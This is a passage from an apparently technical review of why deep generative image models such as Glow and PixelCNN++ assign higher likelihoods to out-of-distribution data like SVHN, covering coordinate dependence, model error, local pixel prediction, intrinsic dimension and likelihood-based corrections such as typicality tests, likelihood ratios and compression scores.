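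Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out that the decomposition doesn't directly apply if images lie on a lower-dimensional surface within pixel space, because a distribution on such a surface has no ordinary density over the pixels. Caterini and others trained a flow on FashionMNIST whose density is confined to such a surface, and it gave MNIST lower likelihoods than FashionMNIST. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that such models may be less sensitive to entropy, but they haven't tested that explanation.

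### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Entropy depends on which numbers we use to record the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose edge length $x$ varies between 0 and 1 centimetre with density $2x$, so larger cubes are more common. An inspector could record the edge length, the area of one face or the volume. Each determines the other two, so all three records contain the same information. The change-of-variables formula gives the density in each case.

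| Quantity recorded | Density | Cube with edge 0.1 | Cube with edge 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length, $x$ | $2x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area, $x^2$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, $x^3$ | $2/(3x)$ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

If three inspectors reject cubes with low probability density, the one who measures edges would reject small cubes, the one who measures volumes would reject large cubes, and the one who measures faces would have no basis for rejecting any. All three know the distribution perfectly and agree on every probability, including the 1% chance that a cube's edge is below 0.1. They disagree because recording volume squeezes the small cubes into a tiny interval near zero, which raises their density.

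Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument from this fact. Their premise is that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, re-encoding an input without losing information should not change whether it is an anomaly. They compare this with classification, where a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after an invertible change to its file, and a perfect classifier could learn to label the new version just as well. Density-based detectors violate this principle because an invertible map changes densities by its Jacobian factor.

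Even when a model's density is exactly right, an invertible change of coordinates can make a density-based detector reject whatever points one chooses. If the original density $p$ is positive everywhere on a convex region, and $s$ is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, then some invertible map sends each point $x$ to a point where the new density equals $s(x)$. The map changes only the last coordinate, stretching or squeezing it by a local factor of $p(x)/s(x)$. The detector then rejects the points where $s$ was chosen to be low.

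Checking for typicality doesn't avoid the problem. A suitable invertible map turns the ID distribution into a uniform one on a cube, where every point has density 1. All inputs then have the same density and are equally typical, including those a person would call anomalies.

Le Lan and Dinh show that requiring a particular distribution after the map, such as a standard Gaussian, does not fix the problem in two or more dimensions. For any two points, an invertible map exists that exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It first makes the data uniform in a small region around the two points. It then rotates the inner part of that region by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at the edge, and finally undoes the first step. The rotation swaps the two points without changing any volumes. A flow that maps its training data perfectly to Gaussian noise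 can therefore still place a given image almost anywhere in that noise, and the image's prior density depends on which such map training happens to produce.

Le Lan and Dinh grant that these maps are contrived, but reply that ordinary image coordinates are also the product of arbitrary choices. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to particular subjects, and software later adjusts the range of brightness or shrinks the picture. To show that a perfect density model can fail on ordinary colour values, Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all in various shades of black. About one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. In the picture, the white pixels stand out as the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the range for white, so black and white have the same density. A density-based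 detector flags only the dark grey pixels, which are almost invisible to a person.

The argument is somewhat weaker for stored images. Each pixel value is one of 256 whole numbers, so a particular image file has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the files cannot change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proofs don't carry over directly to discrete data, but argue that somebody still had to choose the discretisation. Treating two similar shades as one value or as two changes the probabilities, much as stretching a coordinate changes a density.

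Their proofs also assume that the ID density is positive everywhere, which rules out the possibility that images of house numbers have zero density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. They defend this by noting that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive across the whole pixel space. The defence is mathematically sound, but a positive density can still be so small that a perfect model would easily reject the image.

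A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because an invertible map multiplies both by the same factor. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it doesn't change either. In the Gaussian example, the KL term is 31.8 nats in all coordinates, but the entropy difference changes from $-323.7$ nats in the original coordinates to $-31.8$ nats in coordinates that make the ID distribution uniform. There it cancels the KL term exactly, and the narrower Gaussian loses its 291.8-nat advantage in average log-likelihood. However, using a ratio as a detector requires choosing a second distribution to represent the anomalies.

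### Why SVHN wins in pixel coordinates

Any ranking can be produced by some choice of coordinates, so explaining how the models rank SVHN and CIFAR-10 requires a calculation in the coordinates they use. Nalisnick and colleagues did this in their 2018 paper for constant-volume flows, the version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values but never scale them.

They approximated the model's log-density near a point $x_0$ by a quadratic function, then averaged it over the foreign data and over the training data. If both collections have their mean at $x_0$, the constant and linear terms cancel and leave

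$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big\}.$$

Here $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices of the two collections, and $\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, which describes its curvature. Where the log-density curves downwards in all directions, as around a peak, data closer to the centre have higher likelihoods.

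For a constant-volume flow with a standard Gaussian prior, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced this to a weighted sum over the three colour channels:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]\approx\tfrac12\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(V_{P,c}-V_{Q,c}).$$

The weight $\alpha_c$ depends on the trained parameters. $V_{P,c}$ and $V_{Q,c}$ are the variances of channel $c$, summed over all 1,024 pixel positions. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these summed variances are as follows.

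| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in every channel, and the squared weights cannot be negative. The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained parameters are, unless all the weights are zero. The same holds for any log-concave prior, such as a Laplace distribution. This would explain why neither stopping training earlier nor averaging five models helped. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and less variance.

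The narrower Gaussian is the simplest case of this. A flow that leaves its input unchanged has constant volume and weights of 1, so the formula gives half the difference in total variance, $\tfrac12(3072-0.81\cdot 3072)\approx 291.8$ nats. This is exact because the Gaussian's log-density is quadratic. The analysis also fits the results on ImageNet. ImageNet, SVHN and the two CIFAR collections have similar means, but ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and the ImageNet model gave SVHN the highest likelihood.

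Nalisnick and colleagues call the quadratic approximation crude, and it also assumes that the means are equal and that the Jacobian term is the same for every image. The means are not quite equal, but they differ by less than 38 levels out of 256 in every dimension. The formula doesn't cover standard Glow, where the Jacobian term varies between images and gave SVHN its higher likelihood.

A more serious limitation is that the channel formula treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores correlations between pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. Their scaled sum, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, then has variance 1.9, and their scaled difference, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, has variance 0.1. A Gaussian model of these data therefore penalises a squared deviation in the difference 19 times as heavily as one in the sum. Smoother foreign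 images might have the same pixel variances but a correlation of 0.95, which raises the variance of the sum only to 1.95 but halves that of the difference to 0.05. Their log-likelihood is then higher by about 0.24 nats on average for every such pair of pixels, although a formula based on pixel variances alone predicts no gain.

The Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to whole images includes such correlations across all 3,072 values. Smoothness can therefore raise the likelihood even in a model that represents only the average image and how pairs of pixel values vary together.

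## Model error and low-level features: what trained models learn

The density arguments can explain why a likelihood detector ranks house numbers (SVHN) above photographs only if house numbers have some density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think they have none, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, even with unlimited samples. If so, a correct model would give SVHN images zero density, which would be enough to detect them all, and the high likelihoods must be errors of the trained models.

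### The case against the typical set

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs with positive density. The typical-set account of Nalisnick and colleagues requires the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN to overlap, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such an overlap has implausible consequences.

A detector can separate two distributions almost perfectly even when their densities overlap, so the impossibility of perfect separation is a weak objection. In the earlier example, the standard Gaussian and the slightly narrower one both have positive density everywhere, yet distance from the origin separates their samples almost without error.

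A wrong model can also detect out-of-distribution data better than a perfect one. If $p$ is the true density and the foreign data have a known density $q$, the best score is the ratio $p/q$, so a model whose density was proportional to $p/q$ would beat $p$ itself. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a published Glow model as the true distribution and briefly training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its AUROC against CelebA faces was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

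Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Take sequences of 100 independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1. A typical sequence has about 75 ones, so the typical set excludes the all-ones sequence. But we could replace one sequence with 75 ones in that set with the all-ones sequence. The set would stay the same size and gain probability, because the all-ones sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times more likely than the one it replaced. The typical set's high probability and small size therefore can't justify treating the all-ones sequence as out-of-distribution.

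The all-ones sequence still looks suspicious because a stuck sensor would often produce it. That judgement depends on which anomalies we expect, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no score works against all anomalies.

They also reinterpret the success of typicality tests. If a model wrongly gives out-of-distribution images very high likelihoods, a test that flags unusually high values will catch them, whatever the true density is. Wang and colleagues' own test checks an image's prediction errors for correlation. They had taken its success as evidence that the models might not be badly calibrated, but good detection results are compatible with both views.

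Zhang and colleagues respond to Le Lan and Dinh's argument from coordinates by saying that no invertible map can give positive density to a point outside the support.

### How small an error is enough

A model can generate convincing images and still make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues consider a true distribution that is uniform over a million images, and a model that spreads 1% of the probability equally over 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has probability $10^{-6}$, which is higher than the $0.99\times10^{-6}$ left for each genuine image. The average log-likelihood of genuine images falls by only about 0.01, from $-13.82$ to $-13.83$. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make them more likely than genuine ones, and the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001.

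The example works because the foreign set is small. Smooth images plausibly occupy much less of pixel space than textured ones. There are about 17 million possible 32-by-32 images of a single colour, but $256^{3072}$ if each pixel can take any colour.

This account fits the entropy decomposition of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. In the example, if the model moves a total probability $\varepsilon$ to the foreign images, the KL term is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The ranking reverses when the entropy gap is large enough to outweigh it. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the bits per dimension reported by Nalisnick and colleagues gave an estimated KL term of 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. If all of this came from misplaced probability, distributed among house numbers as they really occur, then

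$$\varepsilon\approx2^{-1020}\approx10^{-307}.$$

A model could therefore match the CIFAR-10 distribution almost exactly and still reproduce the measured reversal. The error would increase the training loss by only about $10^{-307}$ nats, too little for training to correct, and in practice the model would never generate a house number.

The same calculation shows that the dispute is hard to settle with real images, because we could not determine from any collection of photographs whether the true probability of a house number is zero or $10^{-307}$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of separate supports cannot be tested.

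The models can learn to assign lower likelihoods to out-of-distribution images when their training includes such images. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST with an added loss term that lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits. The AUROC for detecting MNIST rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from $-1{,}550$ to $-1{,}562$.

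Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, had similar success with RealNVP, a flow that uses coupling layers like Glow's. But the improvement didn't extend to other out-of-distribution datasets. After training to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, the flow still gave SVHN likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

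Maximum likelihood training evaluates a model's density only at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values at every training image and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of out-of-distribution images. Both fit the training data equally well, so the architecture and training procedure determine which kind of solution the model learns. They argue that flows learn a general way of encoding images that depends mostly on local pixel correlations.

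The cause lies in the coupling layers. If $x_{\mathrm{id}}$ is the part of the image that a layer leaves unchanged, the rest becomes

$$y_{\mathrm{change}}=\big(x_{\mathrm{change}}+t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the outputs of the layer's neural network, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Larger scale factors increase the Jacobian term and so raise the likelihood. But they also enlarge the latent values, which lowers the prior density. To use large scale factors without this penalty, the layer must first make $x_{\mathrm{change}}+t$ small, so $-t$ has to be a good prediction of the pixels the layer transforms.

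A simplified one-layer calculation shows how prediction error affects the log-likelihood. If the typical prediction error is $\sigma$, the best scale factor is $1/\sigma$, which gives the latent values a variance of 1. Each transformed value then contributes $-\log\sigma-\tfrac12$ to the average log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Halving the error adds $\log 2$, or one bit, for each value. In this model, SVHN's measured advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension would correspond to prediction errors slightly less than half as large as those for CIFAR-10.

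In standard flows, some layers transform alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each transformed pixel has unchanged neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues visualised the predictions of a small RealNVP trained only on FashionMNIST and found that it predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits well. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black in either dataset, and the model's scale factors were especially large in such uniform areas.

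Flows can also predict pixels without nearby information. Kirichenko and colleagues built a three-layer flow that alternately transformed the top and bottom halves of an image. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as expected, but the second predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for unfamiliar digits, because the first had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. The third layer decoded information about the bottom half in the same way. Layers can pass information like this without representing what the image shows.

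The latent vectors keep visible traces of the image. When Kirichenko and colleagues arranged the latent values of an MNIST digit in their original pixel positions, the result was noisy, but the digit's edges were recognisable. Flows add a little random noise to each pixel value before encoding it, and averaging the latent vectors over 40 such draws made the edges clear. The latent vectors of a flow trained on CelebA showed the outlines of SVHN digits and also some edges of ID faces, so even ID latent vectors were not pure noise.

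The flow had also learned something about faces. Kirichenko and colleagues encoded SVHN and CIFAR-10 images with the CelebA flow, replaced the latent values for a central square of 10 by 10 pixels with fresh noise, and decoded the result. The decoded images had a face in the centre and were otherwise almost perfectly preserved. The flow nonetheless usually assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CelebA images, with an AUROC of 0.06, so being able to generate the right content doesn't ensure that the content will affect the likelihood much.

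Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with affine coupling layers, which scale and shift values, and left other types to future work. Their explanation in terms of local prediction extends naturally to PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Cooperation between coupling layers can't be the general cause, because PixelCNN and the flow-matching models of Bomatter and colleagues have no coupling layers and still show the reversal.

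### Changing the architecture or the input

If the reversal occurs because pixels are easy to predict, making them harder to predict should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, each layer transformed a quarter of the image using only the previous quarter, so information had to pass through several layers before it could help predict the region it came from. In the other, the network that computes $s$ and $t$ had to compress its information into a small number of values.

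Both changes reversed the ranking on FashionMNIST, so that clothing had higher likelihoods than digits. The compressed networks used 100, 50 or 10 values, and those with 50 or 10 separated the datasets more clearly. On CelebA, both changes narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had slightly higher likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues report these comparisons as histograms without AUROCs. The results support the proposed mechanism but don't provide a reliable detector.

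Changing the input had a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features instead of the 3,072 pixel values.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 1.00 |
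| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The features still have well over a thousand dimensions, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But the classifier had already learned from labelled photographs which differences matter for recognising objects, so the flow could use information that isn't available from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images alone. Even so, CIFAR-10 against SVHN was the weakest result.

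Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about convolutional flows in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020). Low-level features dominate the likelihoods of these models, and natural image datasets share many of these features, so a model can assign a high likelihood to an image of objects quite different from those it was trained on.

Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, which biases them towards local patterns. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the dataset pairs that are usually difficult, even though the new model fitted its training distribution less well. A better fit therefore doesn't necessarily make a better detector.

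### A prior with the wrong shape

The choice of prior can also cause a model to put density in the wrong place. A standard Gaussian has a single peak, while many datasets form separate clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a flow is continuous and invertible, so it can't split one connected region of noise into two disconnected regions of data. It has to leave some density between the clusters, where out-of-distribution inputs may fall.

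They demonstrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. Foreign points came from a narrow Gaussian midway between the clusters, where there was almost no training data. A flow with a Gaussian prior gave the foreign points an average log-likelihood of $-4.87$, not far below the $-3.25$ it gave to ID points. When the prior was a mixture of two Gaussians, the average for foreign points fell to $-40.11$. This example shows the model error directly, without any assumption about the support of natural images.

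Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a mixture of two components lowered the average log-likelihood of MNIST digits from about $-1{,}372$ to $-2{,}680$. A VAE showed a similar drop. Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained Gaussian-prior models on trousers alone and on sneakers alone, so that the data no longer formed two separate clusters. The reversal persisted, so the mismatch in shape can't be the whole explanation.

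The mixture prior requires dividing the training images into groups in advance, using labels or a clustering algorithm. Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets because the full datasets would need many more clusters.

### Dense regions of low dimension

Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain the reversal by local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which images can vary locally. A grey image that can change only in brightness has a local dimension of 1, even if it contains thousands of pixels. When probability is concentrated around a low-dimensional surface, the density there can be very high even though the total probability is small.

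Suppose a model draws nearly all its samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. With probability $10^{-100}$, it instead draws from a second Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1 in 1,000 directions and 0.01 in the other 2,072. The narrow directions raise the typical log-density of samples from the second Gaussian by $2{,}072\times\ln100\approx9{,}542$ nats, while the small probability of choosing it lowers their log-density by only 230. These samples therefore typically have a log-density about 9,312 nats higher than ordinary ones, but the model would practically never generate one.

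Kamkari and colleagues use a detector that accepts an input as in-distribution only if its likelihood and its local dimension both exceed their thresholds. It can therefore reject a smooth out-of-distribution image that has a high likelihood but a low local dimension. They report that this detector clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

Estimating the local dimension is harder than computing it in an artificial example. For diffusion models, they relied heavily on an estimator developed by Stanczuk and colleagues. It adds slight noise to an image and uses the diffusion model to find the direction in which density increases fastest. Near a smooth surface, that direction points back towards the surface at nearly a right angle. Repeating this with different noise reveals all the perpendicular directions. A matrix calculation called a singular value decomposition counts them, and subtracting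 the count from the total number of dimensions gives the local dimension. For a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, all the directions lie along one line, so the estimate is $3-1=2$.

This takes a lot of computation for images. A CIFAR-10 image can have up to 3,072 perpendicular directions, and each evaluation of the network gives at most one of them. Testing a single image may therefore require thousands of evaluations and then decomposing a large matrix. Kamkari and colleagues also found that, on image datasets, the estimates differ greatly from those of established methods. They suggest that the detector still works because it only needs to rank images by dimension.

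The geometric argument describes how a trained model distributes probability, and it applies whether or not that distribution is accurate. Even a perfect model could have a dense, low-dimensional region if some real in-distribution images lie there, and an imperfect model could also have one because it wrongly placed a little probability there.

### Checking models against a known density

To test whether models misjudge density away from their training data, researchers need a distribution whose density they know. Wang and colleagues created one by training a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treating its distribution as the true one. They generated 80,000 images from it and used them to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model. An energy-based model assigns each image a number called its energy and makes density proportional to the exponential of minus that energy.

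Wang and colleagues made outliers by setting half of the VAE's 64 latent values to zero before decoding. This moves the latent vector towards the densest point of the prior, so the images should have unusually high density. They confirmed this using a close lower bound on the VAE's log-likelihood. A correct model should therefore assign these outliers higher density than ordinary samples.

Both trained models assigned higher likelihoods to the outliers on average. But under the energy-based model, the likelihoods of outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more than under the true distribution, because the model underestimated how much higher the density was at the outliers.

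The experiment with the VAE shows that an energy-based model can give outliers relatively low likelihoods because the model is wrong. Some researchers had taken this behaviour as a sign of better calibration. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on real CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.529, which is close to chance but much better than the 0.16 of PixelCNN++. Given the VAE result, the better AUROC doesn't show that the energy-based model's density is more accurate.

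The experiment has two limits. Wang and colleagues constructed outliers that lie within the support of the known distribution, whereas Zhang and colleagues deny that images of house numbers do. Wang and colleagues also couldn't run the reverse test, with an energy-based model as the true distribution, because sampling from such models depends on improvised procedures that don't reliably follow the model's density.

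### Which failures need model error

Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihoods to altered ID images than to ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 presumably includes some photographs that are slightly blurred or low in contrast, so the true density near such images is positive. If a corruption also makes images smoother and confines them to a smaller volume, the corrupted images can have a higher true density than ordinary photographs. The AUROC of 0.20 that Bomatter and colleagues measured on blurred photographs might therefore persist with a perfect model.

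If the content of house-number images never occurs in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density, and the observed reversal would require model error. But that error could be as small as a misplaced probability of $10^{-307}$, so fitting the CIFAR-10 data more accurately can't be expected to remove it.

The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10 against the non-overlapping categories of CIFAR-100, where PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.49. If the categories are exclusive, a perfect model would separate them completely, but the likelihood here barely depends on what the images show. A likely reason is that the model relies on local prediction. Photographs from the same source have similar textures, so their pixels should be about equally easy to predict.

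## Corrections that keep the likelihood

The likelihood has a fairly predictable bias towards smooth, simple images, so many researchers have tried to correct it instead of abandoning it. Some corrections treat an unusually high likelihood as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution, and others compare the likelihood with a second quantity that has a similar bias. Most of them improve detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that motivated them, but several make detection worse on pairs where the plain likelihood already worked.

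### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

Nalisnick and colleagues designed their typicality test, which flags likelihoods on either side of the average, for a batch of $M$ images $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_M$. The test statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(\tilde x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they drew 50 batches of the same size from held-out ID images and took the 99th percentile of their statistics. This requires no foreign data, but all the images in a batch should come from the same source. If one image has a log-likelihood 300 nats above the average and another 300 nats below it, they cancel and the batch looks normal.

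Larger batches help because averaging over $M$ images shrinks the random variation between in-distribution batches by a factor of $\sqrt M$, while a consistent difference in likelihood stays the same size. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

The test assumes that foreign images have a different average log-likelihood from ID images. By the entropy decomposition, a foreign distribution $Q$ violates this assumption under a perfect model of $P$ whenever

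$$H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=H(P).$$

The narrower Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9 satisfies this equation when its centre moves by about 0.44 in every coordinate. Larger batches would not help the test detect this shift. But averaging the 3,072 coordinates of a single sample would reveal it, because the average would be about 24 standard errors from zero.

The test fails in similar ways with trained models. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the photographs and keep the faces. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces.

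A detector usually has to judge one image at a time. With $M=1$, the test becomes a two-sided threshold on the likelihood, and its results vary widely. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.845 with Glow. Kim and Yoon measured 0.493 with their Glow and 0.887 with ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual layers. The plain likelihood scored about 0.08 with both Glow models, so the difference between their two-sided results may come from how widely the likelihoods of ID images spread around their mean.

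CelebA faces scored below 0.5 in all three cases, although the plain likelihood had scored above 0.5. Bomatter and colleagues found the same with flow matching. They explain that a two-sided test can fail when the likelihoods of out-of-distribution data overlap with those of in-distribution data and are more concentrated. Many CIFAR-10 photographs are then further from the average likelihood than the faces are.

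### Adding more statistics

Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues introduced, extends the two-sided test to several statistics $T_1,\dots,T_k$ of each image. It fits a smooth one-dimensional density $\hat q_j$ to the values of each statistic on the training images, then computes

$$S_{\mathrm{DoSE}}(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log \hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big).$$

A high DoSE score means that the image's statistics have rare values. For flows, these statistics are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent vector under the prior, and the Jacobian term. DoSE needs no foreign data, but someone must choose statistics that will be unusual for foreign images.

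Adding the logarithms treats the three statistics as independent, even though the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. Suppose the prior and Jacobian terms normally rise and fall together. An image with one moderately high and the other moderately low would be unusual, but all three statistics could each look ordinary on their own. In practice, DoSE has some of the same weaknesses as the two-sided test, and Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.432 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

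Bergamin and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Combined Statistical Tests*, add the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. They combine the typicality test with Rao's score test, a classical test with the statistic

$$s(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)^{\top}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x).$$

The gradient shows how to change the parameters to make the image more likely. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much these gradients normally vary. After training, the gradients of ID images should average to roughly zero, so an unusually large gradient suggests an OOD image. The test needs a separate gradient for every image, and $F$ is so large for a deep model that practitioners have to approximate it.

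Fisher's method then combines the p-values of the two tests into $-2(\ln p_1+\ln p_2)$. If the tests are independent, two p-values of 0.04 give a combined p-value of about 0.012. But the tests may be dependent. For a Gaussian model with identity covariance whose only parameter is its mean $\mu$, the gradient is $x-\mu$ and $F$ is the identity matrix. The score statistic is then $\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2$, which is a function of the likelihood, so the second test adds no information and treating the tests as independent counts the same evidence twice.

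### Dividing by a background model

Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the reversal on an image's background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. They train a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the training images. The perturbations should destroy the content but keep the background statistics, so the second model learns only the background. The score is

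$$S_{\mathrm{ratio}}(x)=-\big(\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\mathrm{bg}}(x)\big).$$

If both models represent the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The average log-ratio for foreign data also has no entropy term:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\mathrm{bg}}}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{bg}})-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

A simple foreign dataset therefore does not automatically score higher. But the ratio ranks the two groups correctly on average only if the main model's advantage over the background model is larger on ID images than on foreign ones. This depends on the perturbation. Serrà and colleagues also point out that the method has two settings to choose.

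Kim and Yoon tested the ratio with a 20% chance of perturbing each pixel. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.851 with ResFlow and from 0.081 to 0.848 with Glow. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.108 with Glow but was still 0.964 with ResFlow, so the failure depends on the flow as well as the data. A different perturbation rate might have prevented it, but a user without out-of-distribution examples would have no direct way to check.

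### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues avoid training a background model by using an ordinary image compressor. If a lossless compressor $C$ turns an image of $D$ values into $|C(x)|$ bits, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{comp}}(x)=-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x)-\frac{|C(x)|}{D}.$$

This is also a likelihood ratio, because an image that compresses to $b$ bits has probability $2^{-b}$ under the model implied by the compressor. The method assumes that the compressor models images in general, and that the trained model does better than the compressor only on the kind of image it has learned. A simple out-of-distribution image may have a high likelihood, but it also compresses well, so the two effects should cancel.

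For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was between $-0.90$ and $-0.96$. Compressed size alone ranked SVHN about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 for compressed size and 0.083 for the likelihood. Subtracting one from the other raised the AUROC to 0.950 with FLIF, a modern compressor.

The AUROC depends on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Serrà and colleagues report two PNG results, 0.950 and 0.787. The table with 0.950 matches their FLIF results on every dataset, so its PNG label is probably wrong. The same figures appear in their comparison of model sizes, where enlarging Glow seems to raise the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.950. If the 0.950 comes from FLIF, most of that gain is due to the compressor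 and not the larger model.

Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with flow-matching models and PNG, and also tested WAIC, an ensemble score. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | Likelihood | Compressed size subtracted | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
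| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 |

The result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is close to the lower PNG figure of Serrà and colleagues, who did not test models trained on SVHN or CelebA. When SVHN is the ID data, images from other datasets are more complex, and the plain likelihood already detects them. Their compressed sizes are also larger, so subtracting these from their scores removes part of the gap that separates them from SVHN images.

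For CelebA against SVHN, the correction made the reversal worse. A correction can do this even if it narrows the gap between the datasets' average scores. Suppose the scores of both datasets follow Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, and the foreign dataset's average is 1 below the other's, which gives an AUROC of 0.24. If the correction reduces the gap to 0.6 and both standard deviations to 0.3, the scores overlap less and the AUROC falls to 0.08.

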